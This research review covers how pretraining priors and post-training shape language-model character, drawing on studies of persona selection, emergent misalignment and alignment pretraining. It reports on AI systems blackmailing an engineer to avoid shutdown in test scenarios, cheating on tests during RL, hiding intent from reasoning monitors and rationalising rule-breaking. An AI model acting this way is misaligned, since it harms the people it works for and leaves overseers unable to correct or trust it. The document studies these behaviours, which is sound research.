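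In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and the resulting model, LIMA, followed instructions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Later that year, Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a method that uses a carefully designed prompt to get base models to act as assistants without changing any parameters. They also found that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

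These results show that it takes little to make a base model answer like an assistant. They are weaker evidence about honesty or refusal, because a model can sound like an assistant and still lie. Researchers also disagreed early on about the hypothesis itself. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites work in which performance kept improving as post-training data increased, which suggests that the extra data taught more than style.

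Part of the disagreement came from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. The complexity of a task $T$ at a score of $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

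This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a few changed parameters, so LIMA and URIAL are two ways of writing a short program. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length.

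Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which covered maths, translation and following instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is 14 gigabytes, about 90,000 times larger. But getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude.

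None of the tasks tested honesty or refusal. A short program would also be less reassuring about conduct than it sounds, because a single bit is enough to switch a model between two opposite characters.

*Represented but misread* (2026) swaps internal states between base and post-trained versions of the same models to examine how deep the change goes. From the middle layers onwards, swapping the states that represented a text did not change the model's judgment of it, which supports the superficial view. However, post-training had also changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model draws on the text when processing the question, and these changes affected the quality of the judgment. The paper calls its support for this view partial.

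### Selecting a character

The best-developed account of what alignment training selects comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). *The Persona Selection Model* proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. On this account, post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. The paper credits the idea to earlier writers, including Hubinger and colleagues in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

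The account predicts that training the Assistant on a response will make it more like the sort of character who would give that response. Text about a character should also teach the model to act as that character, even without examples of its behaviour. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training contained no such answers.

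When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded a secret interest in paperclips, so the goal almost certainly came from pretraining text.

Lu and colleagues also found evidence in the models' internal activity, where a direction they call the "Assistant Axis" tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may find reused representations more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for their own account look stronger than it is.

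### Narrow training can select the wrong character

If training selects a character, it can select a bad one by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

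A Bayesian calculation shows why the framing might matter. Suppose a malicious programmer would put a security hole in 90% of their programs, and an honest one in 1%. Each insecure program multiplies by 90 the odds that its author is malicious. Even if the odds start at one in a million, four insecure programs raise them to about 66 to 1. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a course, an honest programmer would write it too, and the odds hardly change. Developers can use this in "inoculation prompting", which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour no longer implies a bad character.

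The calculation can't literally describe what happens, because Betley and colleagues' model still answered most questions normally after 6,000 examples. But there is some direct evidence that a persona is involved. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Since the responses were the same, any difference in the network's activity came from the description. That difference lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects.

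Nadaf then removed those directions from the network's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the fine-tune used something already in the model. It doesn't show that pretraining put it there, because Nadaf looked for the directions only in a model that had already been through alignment training. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked more than a change of character. The original contrast between insecure code and the educational version did not replicate in this smaller model's answers. Insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and the educational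 version 4.5 to 8.0%.

RL can produce the same effect even when nobody chooses harmful examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in RL. Standard alignment training then made them behave safely in chat-like conversations, but they remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The misalignment disappeared when pretraining-style documents broke the association between cheating on tests and being a bad character. The persona account predicts this result, because the documents changed what cheating implied about the character.

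### Good behaviour can spread too

The hopeful reading is right only if the same mechanism also works in the other direction, and there is now fairly good evidence that it does. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models with the same amount of RL, one on the standard data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by realistic conversations in which the reward depended on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

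The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the team limited the new conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, it scored 40.0% for not cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 13.6% for the standard model.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, so the conversations alone do not explain the original gain. More frequent refusals explain some of that gain, since the refusal rate on alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they compared only prompts that both models had answered.

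Supervised training can have a similar effect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on safety examples about harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer in other categories, including some that the training data specifically excluded. Models trained on answers in the style of a particular ethical theory also tended to adopt that theory's other views, though some much more fully than others.

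If models already represent something like a conscientious person, we would expect narrow training to improve their behaviour broadly. Observing this improvement doesn't prove that they do, because neither experiment traced the new behaviour back to pretraining. RL might instead have built a general habit of caution that the base model did not have.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

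A more direct test is to change the pretraining text and see whether behaviour changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They removed most of that text for one model. For another, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly in high-stakes situations, and for a third, documents in which they behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the total.

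They then asked each base model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, first for scenarios like those in the added documents and then for scenarios the documents did not cover.

| Text about AI | Covered scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
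| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning and a round of preference training. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with extra aligned text chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

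After the same post-training, the model that had trained on extra stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. These stories did have a lasting effect in some versions where they were added late in training, so timing seems to matter as well as content. The results come from multiple-choice answers by fairly small models, with one training run per condition and no RL. The added text also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

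Anthropic has reported similar effects in its Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model seems to have fallen back on its pretrained prior and continued a dramatic story about an AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

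Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation had a surprisingly weak effect by comparison, reducing misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements lasted through RL.

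Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a much more fragile effect. They invented a shipping business in which an AI dispatcher could either follow a charter of fair rules or maximise profit. They first trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text, about half of it describing dispatchers who follow the charter. The model then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

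The selection account roughly predicts this result. The 164 examples contain information about which motive is right, while the other 8,028 don't and so leave the choice to the prior. If each of the 164 only doubled the odds in favour of profit, 20 of them would multiply the odds by about a million. The result is a bigger problem for the hopeful reading, because real rewards are rarely 98% free of mistakes. A good prior can determine behaviour that training leaves open, but it can't be expected to outweigh training that consistently favours something else.

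The problem is hard to notice in conversation, because the model with the 164 contrary examples still described and endorsed the charter about as much as the other model did. When Baines and colleagues taught a different model the task with RL instead of SFT, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 points, compared with 34 after SFT. With written reasoning switched on, that model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing profit.

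### Does alignment spring back?

A model might also return to its old behaviour after only a little contrary training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a fine-tuned model to two connected springs, one stiff and one soft. The stiff spring stands for behaviour learned from the large pretraining set, and the soft one for behaviour learned from the small alignment set. Later training stretches both, but mostly the soft one. In the paper's theory, which assumes the model learns all the data together, the change in fit to each data set is inversely proportional to its size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, later training would damage the aligned behaviour about 1,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

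They tested this in two ways. For the first, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected each version's responses. They then trained earlier versions on later responses, and later versions on earlier responses. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different target texts, so some of the difference could mean only that the earlier versions' responses are easier to predict.

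The second test is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the good training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. In a comparison of models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in models with more pretraining. If the trend with size continued, alignment would become more fragile as models grew.

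Some evidence suggests that it doesn't continue, at least after a lot of RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through their beneficial-trait RL and one from before RL. On a general test of misalignment, the first lost 0.08 points and the second lost 0.36. The beneficial traits may not be responsible for the difference, since a large amount of any RL might make a model harder to change. Either explanation would limit what we can conclude from Ji and colleagues' experiments, which used much smaller models and only supervised training.

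RL that directly rewards bad behaviour seems to eventually override character training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, using documents, SFT and RL. They then used RL to reward breaking two of its rules, against causing harm and against cheating on evaluations. After 60 steps of RL that rewarded harm, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of a set of test requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same RL. After 120 steps there was little difference. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on programming tasks.

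Character training did change how the models justified harmful answers. In 92% of those answers, the character-trained models reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model. They kept using the language of their principles after their behaviour had changed, as did the dispatcher that quoted its charter before choosing profit. Some of the trained behaviour also lasted through RL. The character-trained models cheated less than the original on a set of text tasks unlike the programming tasks used in RL, and one measure of lying barely rose.

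### Does a pretrained model need to discover reward tampering?

A prior learned from human text also includes knowledge about rewards. Reward tampering means interfering with the reward instead of doing the task. An agent that starts from random weights has to discover a way to do this by chance before RL can reinforce it. Some AI safety writers argue that a pretrained model can skip this step because its training text already describes AI systems that seize control of their reward.

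The argument holds even if the model has no goals at first. Suppose researchers train a model to make people smile, a task that often appears in discussions of AI risk. The model may sometimes continue the text as if it were the AI in one of those discussions, and try to manipulate the measurement of smiles. If it does so once in 100,000 responses, a run with a million responses will include about ten attempts. If they succeed and score better than honest work, RL makes this unwanted strategy more common, because the model's coverage already includes it.

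A common reply is that knowing about reward is different from being motivated by it. People know that their brains have a reward system, but most don't organise their lives around stimulating it. This is a good objection to the claim that a pretrained model will seek reward from the start, but it doesn't refute the claim that RL could reinforce an attempt at reward tampering that began as imitation. That would require a training environment where tampering is possible and increases reward.

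*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested two models that had learned to cheat during RL on programming tasks. Both were more sensitive than the original models to the beliefs they had been taught about the grader. This suggests that learning to cheat can make a model more sensitive to what earns reward in general. The study doesn't show where the first attempts at cheating came from, so the part of the argument about pretrained knowledge remains largely untested.

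One proposed remedy is to reward a model's reasoning, which people can inspect, instead of its results. But a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning for unacceptable actions. Khursheed and colleagues cite evidence that training models against a monitor of their reasoning teaches them to hide their intent, and they followed recommended practice by not supervising the reasoning during RL.

Hubinger and colleagues raise a different problem with relying on what a model has learned from text. A good predictor of future text would have to predict the writing of other AI systems, some of which might be dangerous. If asked for an excellent piece of safety research, the model might then produce what a deceptive AI would write to look helpful. The researchers suggest setting conditions under which the model predicts human authors, but this gets harder as AI systems write more of the world's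 text.

### Could longer RL overtake the prior?

Goal-directed behaviour can also arise without pretrained characters. Neural networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through RL from random weights, without human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to learn behaviour that belongs to no persona. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

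They also describe a possible intermediate case, in which every response still sounds like a recognisable character but RL has changed how the model chooses among characters. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention. None of those characters would need to want engagement, so examining them one at a time would not reveal what the system as a whole was doing.

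One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was predicting the result of the flip rather than speaking as the Assistant. In one example, it gave the result that led to the preferred task a probability of 88%, and the other result 1%. Over many variations, the base model usually stayed close to 50% for each. If post-training had only selected a character and left the rest of the predictive model unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have stayed close to 50% too.
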